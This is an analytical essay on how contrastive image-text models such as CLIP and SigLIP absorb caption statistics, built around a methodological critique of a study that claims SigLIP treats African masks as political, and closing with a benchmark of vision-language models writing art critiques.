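The term ln( p(c | i) / p(c) ) is called pointwise mutual information. It is positive if the caption is more common with this image than in general, negative if it is less common, and zero if it is equally common. The other term, ln ν, is the same for every pair, so b can absorb it. With a batch of 32,768, ln ν is about 10.4.

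CLIP's loss also leads to pointwise mutual information. The probability that caption c is the correct one in the batch for image i equals the ratio p(c | i) / p(c), divided by the sum of these ratios for all the captions in the batch. CLIP's first fraction has the same form, with exp(s) in place of the ratio, so it gives the correct probability when s equals the pointwise mutual information plus a constant. The first half of the loss would allow a different constant for each image and the second half a different one for each caption, so only a single constant for all pairs satisfies both. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) state the result for the limit of very large batches in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*.

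The idea is older than either model. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec, which learns embeddings of words from their neighbours in a text, approximates pointwise mutual information minus the logarithm of the number of wrong examples, as *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) describes.

### Two invented examples

Suppose the word "resistance" appears in 1% of all captions in a dataset, but in 6% of captions for African masks and 0.5% of captions for European paintings. These figures are invented, and treating one word as a whole caption is a simplification.

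| Images | Captions with "resistance" | Divided by the overall 1% | Ideal score, apart from the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| African masks | 6% | 6 | ln 6 = 1.79 |
| European paintings | 0.5% | 0.5 | ln 0.5 = −0.69 |

The scores reflect how people caption these works, regardless of what the images show. A carver may have made one of the masks for a harvest festival, and 94% of the mask captions don't mention resistance. The score is still positive because the 6% that do are a larger share than usual. A European painting of an uprising could score low if people captioned such paintings only with a title and a date.

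The gap between masks and paintings is 2.48, the natural logarithm of 12, because the word is twelve times as common with masks. If the model's scale is 100, that gap is only about 0.025 in cosine similarity. Differences of a few hundredths can therefore reflect large differences in how often a word appears in captions.

Labels of origin work differently. Suppose caption writers name the origin of 40% of French paintings and 40% of Yoruba carvings, and use each label only for those works. If French paintings make up 10% of the images and Yoruba carvings 0.1%, "French" appears in 4% of all captions and "Yoruba" in 0.04%. Dividing 40% by each of these figures gives ratios of 10 for "French" and 1,000 for "Yoruba", so the ideal scores are 2.30 and 6.91.

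So the model would tie the carvings to their origin much more strongly than it ties the paintings to theirs, although the writers treated both alike. If the writers had named the origin of 80% of the carvings, "Yoruba" would also have been twice as common overall, and the ratio would still be 1,000. A strong link between a non-Western work and its ethnic label may therefore show only that such works are rare in the data. This weakens any test of the ethnic half of the interpretive asymmetry that relies on matching scores. The problem affects the political half less, because people can write "resistance" about art from anywhere, so how often they use the word affects the score.

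### Where the ideal case fails

A real model cannot store a separate score for every image and caption. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) summarises a proof that embeddings of d numbers cannot exactly reproduce a table of pointwise mutual information if the table's rank, roughly the number of independent patterns in it, is greater than d + 1. CLIP's embeddings have several hundred numbers each, and they have to cover everything people photograph. Uesaka and colleagues add that training may stop short of the best solution, and that a single point represents a broad text poorly. "A photo of dogs" should cover every picture that "a photo of poodles" covers and many more, and "African art" should likewise cover every picture that "Baule portrait mask" covers and many more.

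SigLIP may also fall further short of the ideal than CLIP. Uchiyama and colleagues trained small models on artificial data with known probabilities. In all ten versions of the test, the ratios estimated with CLIP's loss accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the true ratios. With SigLIP's loss, the figure ranged from 9% to 99%. The result may not hold for full-sized models.

Rare words are another difficulty. If "Baule" occurs in 20 captions and one dealer wrote half of them, the model will learn that dealer's habits. Training may also use only the start of a caption. In their English-language experiments, Zhai and colleagues kept at most 16 tokens (words or parts of words) of each caption, whereas CLIP's limit was 76. A museum caption that starts with the object, people, country, date and material could use up 16 tokens before any interpretation. If a released version of SigLIP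 has the same 16-token limit, long interpretive captions can hardly explain its associations.

Finally, images that look alike get similar embeddings, so an association can spread from one kind of object to another. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) cites an example of shared features, a single unit in CLIP that responded to drawings of Spider-Man, people dressed as him and the written word "spider". Associations can also spread between words that often occur together. Photographs of demonstrations often show people in masks, so a model might connect African masks with politics even if no caption described African masks as political. If Venetian carnival masks also scored as political, that explanation would look more likely than the caption hypothesis.

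### Do real associations follow the data?

Girrbach and colleagues tested this for gender, using their labels for nearly 200 million pictures of people in LAION-400M. The labels came from a classifier trained on examples that three other models had labelled the same way. Two human checkers agreed with each other about race barely more often than they agreed with the classifier. The classifier never confused men with women in the sample they checked, though it sometimes assigned a gender when a checker found the picture unclear.

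The researchers then took 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated what share of the images with that word in their captions showed women, leaving out images that showed both men and women. They compared this share with the bias of a CLIP model trained on the same dataset, measured as how much closer the word's embedding was to pictures of women than to pictures of men.

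The correlation was between 0.75 and 0.84, depending on the test pictures. Differences between words in the data therefore accounted for 57% to 71% of the differences between words in the model. Other CLIP models gave similar results, and the figures for two early versions of Stable Diffusion were 64% and 63%. The paper sums this up as 60–70% of gender bias, but the percentage describes variation between words, not the share of any particular word's bias that the data caused. If a model exactly doubled every imbalance in its data, the data would account for all the variation between words, but half of each bias would still come from the model.

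The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions combined the chosen words with people who were not white. The link was also weaker for a second list of words with more adjectives and general concepts. Both limits matter for art because works from outside Europe and North America are probably also scarce in the data, and "political" and "universal" are adjectives.

In LAION-400M, men appeared with crime-related words 57% more often than their share of the dataset would predict. This fits an older result in *Evaluating CLIP* (2021). When the available labels included "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person", CLIP assigned one of these to 16.5% of images of men and 9.8% of images of women. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the captions used to train CLIP had the same imbalance as LAION-400M's.

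In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) calculated the pointwise mutual information of pairs of words in LAION-400M's captions, using only words that occurred more than 10,000 times. They then generated 200,000 pictures that each combined two things. A CLIP model trained on the dataset recognised an object more often when captions usually mentioned it with the other thing in the picture. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pictures with the most strongly associated pairs than for the 5% with the least. The gap was almost as large in bigger models.

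They also showed that the effect reaches models that write about images. LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder, answered questions more accurately when the words in the question and answer often occurred together in captions. It also tended to answer "yes" to questions that combined such words, whether or not "yes" was correct. If "mask" and "resistance" often appeared together in captions, asking such a model "Is this mask about resistance?" would be a poor test of how it interprets the mask. Qu and Xie reduced the problem by training CLIP further on photographs with unlikely objects pasted into them. This cut the gap on similar photographs from ten points to one but brought little improvement on the generated pictures.

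### Markedness in faces

In the best-known test of markedness in CLIP, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) used FairFace, a collection of photographs that crowd workers had sorted into seven racial or ethnic groups. For each photograph, they compared CLIP's score for "a photo of a person" with its scores for seven texts that also named a group. The text without a group name scored highest for 47.9% of white faces, but for under 17% of faces in every other group and under 1.5% of East Asian, Indian and Southeast Asian faces.

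The results for age suggest that markedness isn't always a sign of prejudice. When the alternatives named age ranges, the plain text came first for 58% of people in their thirties but for under 1% of children under ten. People naturally write "child" under a picture of a child because it is more specific than "person".

*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* later made a simpler comparison, between the plain text and one that named the person's own group. The table shows how often the plain text won, for white faces and for the other groups. (A high figure means that the group is unmarked, though the study calls this "high markedness".)

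| Dataset | White | Black | Asian | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalFace | 51.15% | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.90% | 6.63% |
| FairFace | 54.12% | 3.92% | 3.88% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| UTKFace | 32.58% | 2.89% | 4.07% | 20.84% | 11.59% |

CausalFace provides the strongest evidence. It uses computer-generated faces and changes a face's apparent race while keeping the expression, lighting, clothing and background as similar as possible. The gap between white faces and the others was still about 50 percentage points, so differences in how people photographed the groups can't explain much of it.

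The results for gender are much less stable. Wolfe and Caliskan found that the plain text came first for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women in FairFace. The later study found 0% for both in the same collection, and in CausalFace the plain text came first slightly more often for women than for men. Both studies used the same version of CLIP. The later one included only adults from three racial groups, but the wording of the gender labels seems a more likely reason for such a large difference.

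The two studies used the same model, so they don't show that other matching models have a white default. More recently, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* tested two commercial image generators, one from Google and one from OpenAI, with prompts for "a person", "someone" and similar subjects. In more than 96% of the results, the person looked white. Google's model produced more women, and OpenAI's produced more men.

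Caption writers may seldom mention that a person is white, but how often white people appear in the data probably matters too, as frequency did for the Yoruba carvings. Girrbach and colleagues' classifier assigned a race to fewer than half of the people in LAION-400M, and it labelled more than half of those people white. In such a collection, "white" rules out far fewer images than "Black" does, so its ideal score is lower. That alone wouldn't make "a photo of a person" score highest. People also write "white" about shirts and walls, which weakens its connection with faces, and they may use "person" more often for white people.

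### From faces to artworks

These tests make it plausible that a matching model also has defaults for art, so that it matches "a painting" more strongly to a Dutch landscape than to a Nigerian one. But hardly anyone captions an ordinary portrait photograph "white woman", whereas museums and dealers routinely label Dutch paintings "Dutch", so the default could be weaker for paintings, or absent. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* doesn't settle this, because it measures text that a language model writes and doesn't compare artworks.

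A direct test would compare the scores for "a painting", "a Dutch painting" and "a Nigerian painting" on Dutch and Nigerian landscapes of similar size, date and style. It would also need a non-Western tradition that is common in the data, perhaps Japanese prints, and a rare Western one, such as Estonian painting. If Estonian paintings were as marked as Nigerian ones, rarity would be the better explanation.

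Wolfe and Caliskan's other measure would be misleading for art. They calculated the average cosine similarity between images of people in the same group, and took a high average as a sign that CLIP concentrates on what the group has in common. The average was 0.573 for white people and 0.626 for Indian people. A set of masks would score higher than a set of European paintings simply because masks resemble one another, while the paintings could show anything from fruit to a shipwreck.

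Even a clear default for art would show only which works the model connects more closely with their origin. To test whether the model also connects some works more closely with politics, a researcher has to give it political and non-political descriptions of the same works. Boisnard did this by scoring artworks along semantic axes.

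## The test of three models on 301 artworks

Boisnard gave three matching models the same artworks and compared how each one sorted them. The models were OpenAI's CLIP from 2021, OpenCLIP (an open-source version of CLIP trained on LAION's data) and Google's SigLIP from 2023. He wanted to know whether an art historian's answers would depend on which model they used. The answers differed, often by a wide margin. He bases the interpretive sense of algorithmic coloniality on one of these differences, in the scores for African masks.

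### The artworks and the phrases

Boisnard says the works date from the fifteenth to the twentieth century. They include pictures by Rembrandt, Vermeer, Picasso and Edward Hopper, neon signs by Joseph Kosuth, photographs by Larry Clark and fifteen African masks. The masks are the only non-Western works whose scores he discusses, so his results are not evidence about other non-Western art, such as Japanese prints or Nigerian painting. He gives the total as 301, but one of his charts shows 303, which fits his percentages. At least one Rembrandt self-portrait seems to appear twice.

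His files identify most of the Western works by artist and the masks only by number. This makes the results harder to judge, because a political interpretation may be right for some masks. Among the Dan and Mano of Liberia, for example, some masks belonged to men who settled disputes.

To score the works, Boisnard used semantic axes. A semantic axis is a line between the embeddings of two opposed phrases, and a picture's score shows which end it is closer to. Sociologists had already used the method on words. *The Geometry of Culture* (2018) placed "opera" and "jazz" on a line from "woman" to "man" to see which of them a body of text treated as more masculine. Boisnard placed pictures on a line from "apolitical neutral" to "political engaged":

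score(x) = cos(x, "political engaged") − cos(x, "apolitical neutral")

Here x is the embedding of the picture. Boisnard counts any work with a score above zero as political. In OpenAI's CLIP, the fifth mask has a cosine similarity of 0.12366 with "political engaged" and 0.15153 with "apolitical neutral". Its score is 0.12366 − 0.15153 = −0.02787, so he counts it as apolitical.

He began with simpler axes, such as dark against bright, and later added five that had a list of words at each end. The table shows the share of images that fell on one side of each of four axes.

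| Side counted | Opposite side | OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political, engaged | Apolitical, neutral | 33.3% | 4% | 59.4% |
| Human body or face | Building or landscape | 59.7% | 52.1% | 6.9% |
| Colonialism, domination, exoticism, exploitation, otherness | Aesthetic, decorative, formal, timeless, universal | 69.6% | 81.8% | 9.2% |
| Subversion, protest, transgression, critique, resistance | Museum, canon, heritage, masterpiece, tradition | 74.9% | 72.3% | 85.8% |

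African masks ranked first, second, fourth and ninth among SigLIP's most political works. In OpenAI's CLIP, all fifteen had negative scores, from −0.0014 to −0.0279, with an average of −0.015. Boisnard concluded that SigLIP's training had favoured a stereotype in which non-Western art is inherently political and Western art is neutral by default.

None of his axes concerns ethnic identity, so the test addresses the political half of the interpretive asymmetry. The colonial axis, however, mixes the two halves by grouping "otherness" and "exoticism" with "domination".

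### Latent politicization and emergent bias

Boisnard proposes two concepts to explain the results. The first, computational latent politicization, is the process by which political categories form in a model's latent space, the space in which its embeddings lie, without anyone intending it. Boisnard says that the models hold no ideology and do not understand the works politically. He compares training data to an archive in the philosopher Michel Foucault's sense, which makes some statements more likely than others without fixing what people can say.

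The second concept is emergent bias, which forms as a model's many associations become entangled during training. Researchers can detect it only by comparing models that disagree. Boisnard distinguishes it from statistical bias, a measurable departure from a reference distribution, and normative bias, a departure from an ethical or political standard. He argues that neither definition works for art because there is no correct political score for a Vermeer.

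Latent politicization plausibly describes how a model could acquire political associations. Emergent bias is harder to accept. Boisnard says one cannot trace it directly to the statistics of the data, but his explanation for the masks, that their captions were often political, is a claim about those statistics. One would expect such a cause in a model that learns from captions.

He also writes that nobody can correct emergent bias without changing the model's architecture. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. They measured how strongly 131 CLIP models associated groups and objects with pleasant or unpleasant things. The training dataset predicted these associations better than anything else they examined, and architecture had very little effect. If political associations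 behave the same way, a developer who wanted to change them should start with the data.

Looking for disagreement between models can also miss a bias they all share. Suppose writers across the web described African art in political terms and all three models learned the habit equally well. The models would agree, so a researcher would find nothing, even though this is the case in which the colonial explanation would have the most support.

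### Why zero is not the middle

Boisnard's percentages depend on treating zero as the boundary between apolitical and political works. A positive score means only that a picture fits one phrase better than the other, and it may fit neither. In OpenAI's CLIP, the masks' similarities to the two phrases range from 0.10 to 0.17. LAION's cut-off for matching English captions to images was 0.28. That cut-off may not apply exactly to the version of CLIP that Boisnard used, but the masks' similarities are well below it.

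There is also no reason for the scores to centre on zero. Let p and n be the embeddings of the political and apolitical phrases, and m the average embedding of all the pictures, with the picture and phrase embeddings scaled to length 1. Then

score(x) = m · (p − n) + (x − m) · (p − n)

The first part depends on the choice of phrases and on what the pictures have in common, such as being photographs of art. It is the same for every picture, so only the second part distinguishes one picture from another. The first part is unlikely to be exactly zero, because CLIP places images and texts in separate clusters, and some texts are closer than others to nearly all the images. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (Sato, Kiyama and colleagues, 2026) discusses the separation between the clusters, which researchers call the modality gap.

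Two of Boisnard's simpler axes suggest that this shared part can be large. On the axis from "deep shadow" to "bright luminosity", OpenAI's CLIP placed 97.7% of the works on the bright side, although the collection includes Rembrandt, Georges de La Tour and Hopper's *Night Shadows*. On the other axis, SigLIP placed only 6.9% of the works on the side of the human body, although the collection is full of portraits and nudes.

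Boisnard interprets the second result as a preference for realistic bodies. He suggests that the captions in Google's data described modern paintings as "expressionism" or "modern art" and seldom mentioned the bodies in them. But SigLIP also put Vermeer's *The Wine Glass* and Hopper's *New York Movie* on the landscape side, and both show realistic people. He says the architecture in these paintings took precedence over the figures. A constant that pushed every picture towards "building-landscape" would explain the nudes, the Vermeer and the Hopper.

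On the political axis, SigLIP's scores run from −0.0393 to +0.0517. Subtracting 0.052 from every score would leave no works counted as political, and adding 0.04 would make all of them count, without changing their order. The figures of 59.4%, 33.3% and 4% therefore don't show that SigLIP associates art with politics more than the other models do.

Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?*, where they used semantic axes to score thousands of 3D objects with six models. They point out that a score of 0.2 in one model does not mean the same as 0.2 in another, so they compared only how each model ranked the objects.

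The same caution applies to the spread of the scores. Averaged over Boisnard's axes, the standard deviation was 0.044 for OpenCLIP, 0.024 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.014 for SigLIP. He interprets OpenCLIP's wide spread as disorder inherited from the web and SigLIP's narrow spread as coherence, so he calls OpenCLIP's way of seeing "entropic", OpenAI's CLIP's "institutional" and SigLIP's "semiotic". But each model multiplies its cosine similarities by its own scale, so a wide spread may reflect a small scale rather than disorder. For example, an association that amounts to 2 points after scaling would appear as a difference in cosine similarity of 0.04 in a model with a scale of 50, and 0.02 in a model with a scale of 100.

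### Masks and Cubists

The ranking of works within one model is better evidence because it doesn't depend on where zero lies. If the fifteen masks were placed at random among 303 images, four or more would rank in the top ten about once in 1,400 attempts. That figure overstates the evidence, though, because the masks look alike, so their scores tend to move together on any axis. Boisnard doesn't report SigLIP's average score for the masks or how the other eleven ranked.

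The other six works in SigLIP's top ten are European. Four are by Picasso, including at least one Cubist work. The other two are an apocalyptic scene by the German Expressionist Ludwig Meidner and a work by the Italian Futurist Luigi Russolo. A model that treated Western art as neutral by default shouldn't produce this list.

Comparing two works by Picasso keeps the artist's origin constant. One of his Cubist pictures ranked third most political, at +0.0488, while a Blue Period painting was among the ten least political, at −0.0321. The Blue Period is known for its beggars and outcasts, so a critic looking for political subjects might well have ranked the two the other way round. SigLIP seems to respond to how the pictures look, and CLIP is sensitive to style. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) mapped CLIP's embeddings of paintings from the National Gallery of Art in Washington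 and found that works in similar styles tended to be near one another.

The masks could therefore score as political for two reasons. SigLIP may have learned to associate African carving with politics, then extended that association to Cubist pictures that resemble it. Or it may have learned to associate the European avant-garde with politics, as Boisnard himself suggests for the Expressionist works, then extended that association to the masks because Picasso had borrowed from carvings like them. In the second case, the masks would score as political because they look like modern European art, which is almost the reverse of Boisnard's claim. Both explanations could be partly true. A researcher could tell them apart by testing African sculptures that look nothing like a Cubist painting, such as the naturalistic cast-metal heads from Ife in Nigeria.

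OpenAI's list of the ten most political works is also odd, since it includes two works by Ernst Ludwig Kirchner, one of a sleeping woman and one of four bathers. Boisnard takes this to mean that CLIP links politics with avant-garde art as museums and critics discuss it. He could be right, but the axis could instead be measuring something other than politics.

### The choice of words

The axis's two phrases determine what it measures, and they are less opposed than they look. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) compared 71 words with their antonyms in CLIP and found an average cosine similarity of 0.72, whereas true opposites would have −1. The average was 0.87 for words paired with their own negation, such as the same word after "not". At that similarity, the two ends of an axis are √(2 − 2 × 0.87) = 0.51 apart, compared with 2 for true opposites.

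Bux and colleagues left out pairs such as "comfortable" and "uncomfortable" because the embeddings of the two words are nearly identical. "Political" and "apolitical" are such a pair. If their embeddings largely cancel each other out, much of Boisnard's axis may come from the difference between "engaged" and "neutral". "Neutral" also describes colours and backgrounds, and museums usually photograph masks against a plain backdrop. This might help explain why OpenAI's CLIP scored the masks as apolitical.

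The colonial axis has a different fault, which is that the words at one end are mostly pleasant or respectful, such as "timeless", and those at the other are mostly grim, such as "exploitation". Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, found that such differences in tone affect CLIP-based scores even when they have nothing to do with the picture. When they changed only the captions of ordinary photographs, such as one of a bed, adding "African" lowered the score by about 7%, while "American" or "European" raised it by about 1%. Among the adjectives they tried, those with more negative embeddings tended to lower the score more (a correlation of about 0.7). So a work could fall on the aesthetic side of Boisnard's axis just because it fits pleasant words better than unpleasant ones.

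Their result is also modest evidence that CLIP treats African origin differently from European origin, since nothing in the photographs justified the word "African" or "European". But the result concerns beds and other everyday things, and the poorer match with "African" is not evidence about politics.

Boisnard didn't report the political results for other wordings. Girrbach and colleagues note that several studies of bias in CLIP found the results highly sensitive to the choice of prompts and labels. Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues (2025), in *PRSM*, measured the effect in a search task. They had CLIP look for pictures of people with one caption and then with a paraphrase of it, and compared the hundred best matches:

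- Changing "an image of" to "a picture of" left 89% of the top hundred the same.
- Rewriting the whole caption left about 64% the same.
- Replacing the words for the two personal traits, such as "young" and "female", with synonyms left 63% the same.

Boisnard's claim concerns the top ten, so he does not need the full top hundred. A few changed places in the top ten would be enough to alter his claim.

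### Could any result count against the thesis?

The colonial axis offered little support for the idea, suggested by the political axis, that SigLIP had learned to see African masks in terms of colonialism and resistance. SigLIP put just 9.2% of the images, about 28, on the colonial side. OpenCLIP put 81.8% there, although it classed only 4% of the works as political.

Boisnard offers two explanations for SigLIP's low figure. Google's data may contain too little postcolonial criticism, or SigLIP may have learned a distinct form of exoticism that makes it less likely to associate non-Western art with politics. Both explanations are hard to reconcile with his other claims. He earlier attributed the masks' high political scores to captions about colonialism and resistance, and he also writes that SigLIP absorbed the vocabulary of contemporary art criticism. SigLIP's data can hardly contain both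 too much and too little of this kind of writing.

Even if OpenCLIP placed all fifteen masks on the colonial side, it also placed about 233 other images there, and most of the works that Boisnard discusses are Western. A model that connects Western paintings with "exploitation" and "otherness" is not treating them as universal. Boisnard does not report the masks' own scores on this axis, which would be more informative than the overall percentages.

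The more serious problem is that Boisnard has a critical explanation for every outcome. He calls it algorithmic coloniality when SigLIP scores masks as political, and writes that OpenAI's CLIP reproduces the hierarchies of Western museums when it scores them as apolitical. Each explanation is reasonable on its own. Roger Fry and the curators at MoMA did praise African carving for its form while ignoring its purpose, so an apolitical description of a mask can also be reductive. But if political and apolitical scores both count as signs of colonial thinking, no score could be evidence against the charge.

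In his list of limitations, he admits that he chose the words for the axes and that other words would probably give different results. He says this would further confirm his thesis that numbers and meanings do not correspond in a stable way. Different results would support that thesis, but they would also undermine his claim about masks. If a change of wording can turn a mask from political to apolitical, the original score was not good evidence of a stereotype.

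He could avoid the difficulty by saying in advance which result would prove him wrong. For the political half, he should predict that a model gives higher political scores to non-Western works than to comparable Western ones. OpenAI's CLIP would then be a likely counterexample.

### From Picasso to the masks

Boisnard also reports that Picasso's works are drawn towards African masks in the latent space but that the masks are not drawn towards Picasso. He interprets this as a family tree of images that privileges Picasso.

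This one-sidedness could come from neighbour ranks, which are often one-sided, but not from cosine similarity, which is the same in both directions: cos(a, b) = cos(b, a). Suppose two masks have a similarity of 0.9 with each other, a Cubist painting has 0.7 with both, and nothing else in the collection is closer to the painting. The painting's nearest neighbours are then the masks, while each mask's nearest neighbour is the other mask. With fifteen similar masks in the collection, one would expect a one-sided result even if nobody had favoured one kind of art over another. High-dimensional spaces also tend to have hubs, a few points that appear in far more lists of nearest neighbours than others do, as Sato and colleagues explain.

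Alternatively, the pull may be an artefact of the plot. Boisnard drew his maps with t-SNE, a method that flattens a space of many dimensions onto a page. He notes that t-SNE keeps close neighbours together but distorts distances across the whole map, so he asks readers to treat these "curvatures" only as hints. He recommends checking the cosine distances directly, which would be easy but would not reveal a direction.

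### What holds up

Boisnard acknowledges several other weaknesses. He says the collection is large enough to suggest trends but too small for general conclusions, and that choosing the works himself may have biased the results in his favour. He did not check whether the axes overlap, and his method can't separate the influence of a model's training data from that of its architecture. He offers the study as a method and a set of concepts for others to test.

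The best argument in his favour is that every model received the same photographs and words. If the masks simply looked political, they should have ranked high in OpenAI's CLIP as well. The disagreement must therefore come from how the models were built or trained, and the text they learned from is an obvious candidate.

How impressive this result is depends on how often such models normally disagree. Bux and colleagues scored plain grey shapes on three kinds of axes and calculated the correlation between the rankings from each pair of their six models, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

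| Type of axis | Examples | Average correlation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Tall–short, angular–rounded | 0.44 |
| Impressions | Modern–traditional, luxurious–cheap | 0.36 |
| Irrelevant to shape | Loud–quiet, sweet–sour | 0.14 |

These models agreed only moderately about which objects were tall or angular, so it is not very surprising that SigLIP and CLIP disagree about which artworks are political. Their disagreement need not reflect a difference in colonial attitudes. The models also agreed slightly about which grey shapes were loud, which shows that even a consistent ranking can be meaningless.

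Boisnard attributes part of SigLIP's behaviour to its loss, which treats each pairing of image and text separately. The comparison by Bux and colleagues gives this explanation little support. On the axes for impressions, OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP, which share a type of loss and architecture, agreed slightly less than the average pair of models. The successor to SigLIP agreed with some very different models more than the two CLIP models agreed with each other. This also makes the training data look more important, although Ghate and colleagues did not include the loss among the factors they compared.

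Boisnard's warning to art historians holds despite all of these objections. Someone who used OpenCLIP to find political art in a museum's collection would get a different selection from someone who used SigLIP, and neither could tell from the scores alone which selection was better. The claim that SigLIP associates African masks with politics is plausible, but testing it requires a proper comparison group. There is hardly any evidence yet that SigLIP does the same with non-Western art in general.

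### A stronger test

A better experiment would use objects that differ in origin but are otherwise similar. In the Lötschental, a valley in Switzerland, people traditionally wear carved wooden masks at carnival. Like many West African masks, these have exaggerated features and are worn in performances. Japanese Noh masks are also wooden and are made for the stage, but they come from a non-Western country that no European power colonised. A researcher could choose twenty masks of each kind from many carvers, so that one workshop's style did not determine the result.

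The photographs of all sixty masks should also have the same background and lighting, because both can affect a model's results. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) found that changing the backgrounds of pictures shifted the measured gender bias of CLIP models by up to 51%. In one search, for "a photo of an unkind person", only one of SigLIP's ten best matches stayed in the top ten after the backgrounds were blurred. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* found that, for computer-generated faces, a change of lighting moved CLIP's scores about as much as a change of age.

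The next step is to write perhaps ten phrases for each end of the axis, worded like real captions, such as "a work of art made as a political protest" at one end and "a work of art about private life" at the other. Averaging over wordings helps CLIP with ordinary tasks. According to *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (2023), one version of CLIP correctly identified 64.18% of the pictures in ImageNet from the category names alone and 68.57% when researchers averaged over 80 prompts. The result for each wording should also appear separately, in case one unusual word accounts for the whole difference.

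The researcher would then compare group averages. Ghate and colleagues used a standard measure for their association tests:

d = (average score of group X − average score of group Y) / standard deviation of all the scores

A picture's score here is its average similarity to the phrases at one end minus its average similarity to those at the other. Suppose the African masks averaged 0.030 and the Swiss ones 0.018, with a standard deviation of 0.012. Then d = 0.012/0.012 = 1, a large difference. Adding the same amount to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, would not change d, so neither the position of zero nor a model's scale affects it.

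A permutation test would show whether chance could produce such a gap. The researcher shuffles the labels "African" and "Swiss" among the forty masks, recalculates d, and repeats this 10,000 times. If only 30 of the shuffled sets had a gap at least as large as the real one, the probability of getting such a gap by chance would be about 0.3%. The same calculation on an irrelevant axis, such as loud–quiet, would show how large a gap these masks produce when the words have nothing to do with them. A pleasant–unpleasant axis would check whether the model is responding only to the tone of the words.

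The researcher should write down what each outcome would mean before looking at the scores:

| Political scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three groups similar | The model does not distinguish the masks politically by origin |
| African and Japanese masks above Swiss ones | A difference between Western and non-Western objects, as Boisnard's claim requires |
| African masks above both others | Something particular to African masks or to what people write about them |
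| African masks below Swiss ones | Evidence against the political half for that model |

Even with the first outcome, masks in general could score higher than paintings, which would explain SigLIP's top ten without any reference to Africa. To test the claim about art more broadly, the researcher would have to repeat the comparison with paintings of similar subjects and ask specialists which works were about politics, because some difference in scores would be justified if one group had more political works.

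This would not take long, because the models are free to download and need no further training. The test should also include newer models. Bux and colleagues have already run semantic axes on SigLIP 2, from 2025, and on Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2026. If African masks no longer stood out in SigLIP 2, Boisnard's most striking result would apply to a single model from 2023.

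## What models write when asked to interpret art

Most published tests of models that write about images grade the answers against what experts wrote. They measure how much a model gets right about a work, which is related to the interpretive asymmetry but distinct from it.

### The cross-cultural critique study

The broadest of these tests comes from Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*. They had 15 models write critiques of Chinese, Western, Japanese, Korean, Islamic and Indian art. They used 294 pairs of an artwork and an expert's critique, about 50 from each tradition. Each model received the picture with its title, artist and culture, and had to write in both Chinese and English about five levels:

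1. what is visible, such as colour and composition
2. technique
3. symbolism
4. historical context
5. philosophical aesthetics, such as the Chinese idea of *qiyun*, or "spirit resonance"

The levels are based on the work of the art historian Erwin Panofsky, who distinguished between recognising forms, identifying conventional subjects and grasping a work's wider meaning. For each tradition, Yu and colleagues listed the points a critic might discuss at each level. They call these points dimensions and list 165 in total, including 30 for Chinese art and 25 for Western art.

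Scoring had three stages. A program first counted keywords, but its results hardly agreed with the later grades, because a model can write "ink technique" without saying where in the painting the technique appears. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared each critique with the expert's and gave it one to five points for each of five qualities. In the last stage, the researchers adjusted the average of these grades, S, to match human experts:

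S* = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(aS + b)))

They chose a and b using 295 critiques that experts had graded, and tested the formula on another 155. The adjustment reduced the average error by only 1.7%, from 0.454 to 0.446 points, so the final scores are close to Claude's. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, and less about depth, accuracy and cultural fit than about coverage and writing.

| Quality | Average of the 15 models | Highest | Lowest |
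|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 4.14 | 4.55 | 3.76 |
| Coverage of the five levels | 4.02 | 4.49 | 3.50 |
| Depth (symbolism, history and philosophy) | 3.59 | 4.41 | 2.64 |
| Fit with the tradition's own terms | 3.44 | 4.26 | 2.74 |
| Factual accuracy | 3.34 | 3.85 | 2.72 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that models do worse at interpretation than at description. They give no average for each level, so the closest measure of the drop is the gap between coverage and depth, which is about 0.4 points overall. The gap was 0.86 for DeepSeek-VL2, the weakest model, but only 0.08 for Qwen3-VL-235B, one of the two strongest, so the better models of early 2026 hardly showed a drop. These figures combine all six traditions and don't measure the drop for non-Western art in particular.

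### The Western advantage

Critiques of Western art scored highest of the six traditions. The comparison that Yu and colleagues analyse in detail is with critiques of Chinese art, which scored 0.39 points lower, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Thirteen of the 15 models did better on Western art. The gap was widest for GPT-4o-mini, at 1.08 points, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.07 points higher on Chinese art.

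The researchers checked whether the paintings' subjects could explain the gap, but it was practically the same, at 0.40 points, when they compared only landscapes. They did not check whether fame could explain it. Any model has been trained on a great deal of text about Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*, one of the Western works, and few Chinese paintings are as well known in English. The 750 critiques of Chinese art also cover only about 50 works, so a handful of obscure paintings among them would have lowered every model's score.

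Four of the 15 models came from Chinese companies. Only two models did not favour Western art, and one of those was GPT-5.2, so at least three of the four Chinese models favoured Western art. Either training on a lot of Chinese text doesn't remove the gap, or some of the gap comes from the test.

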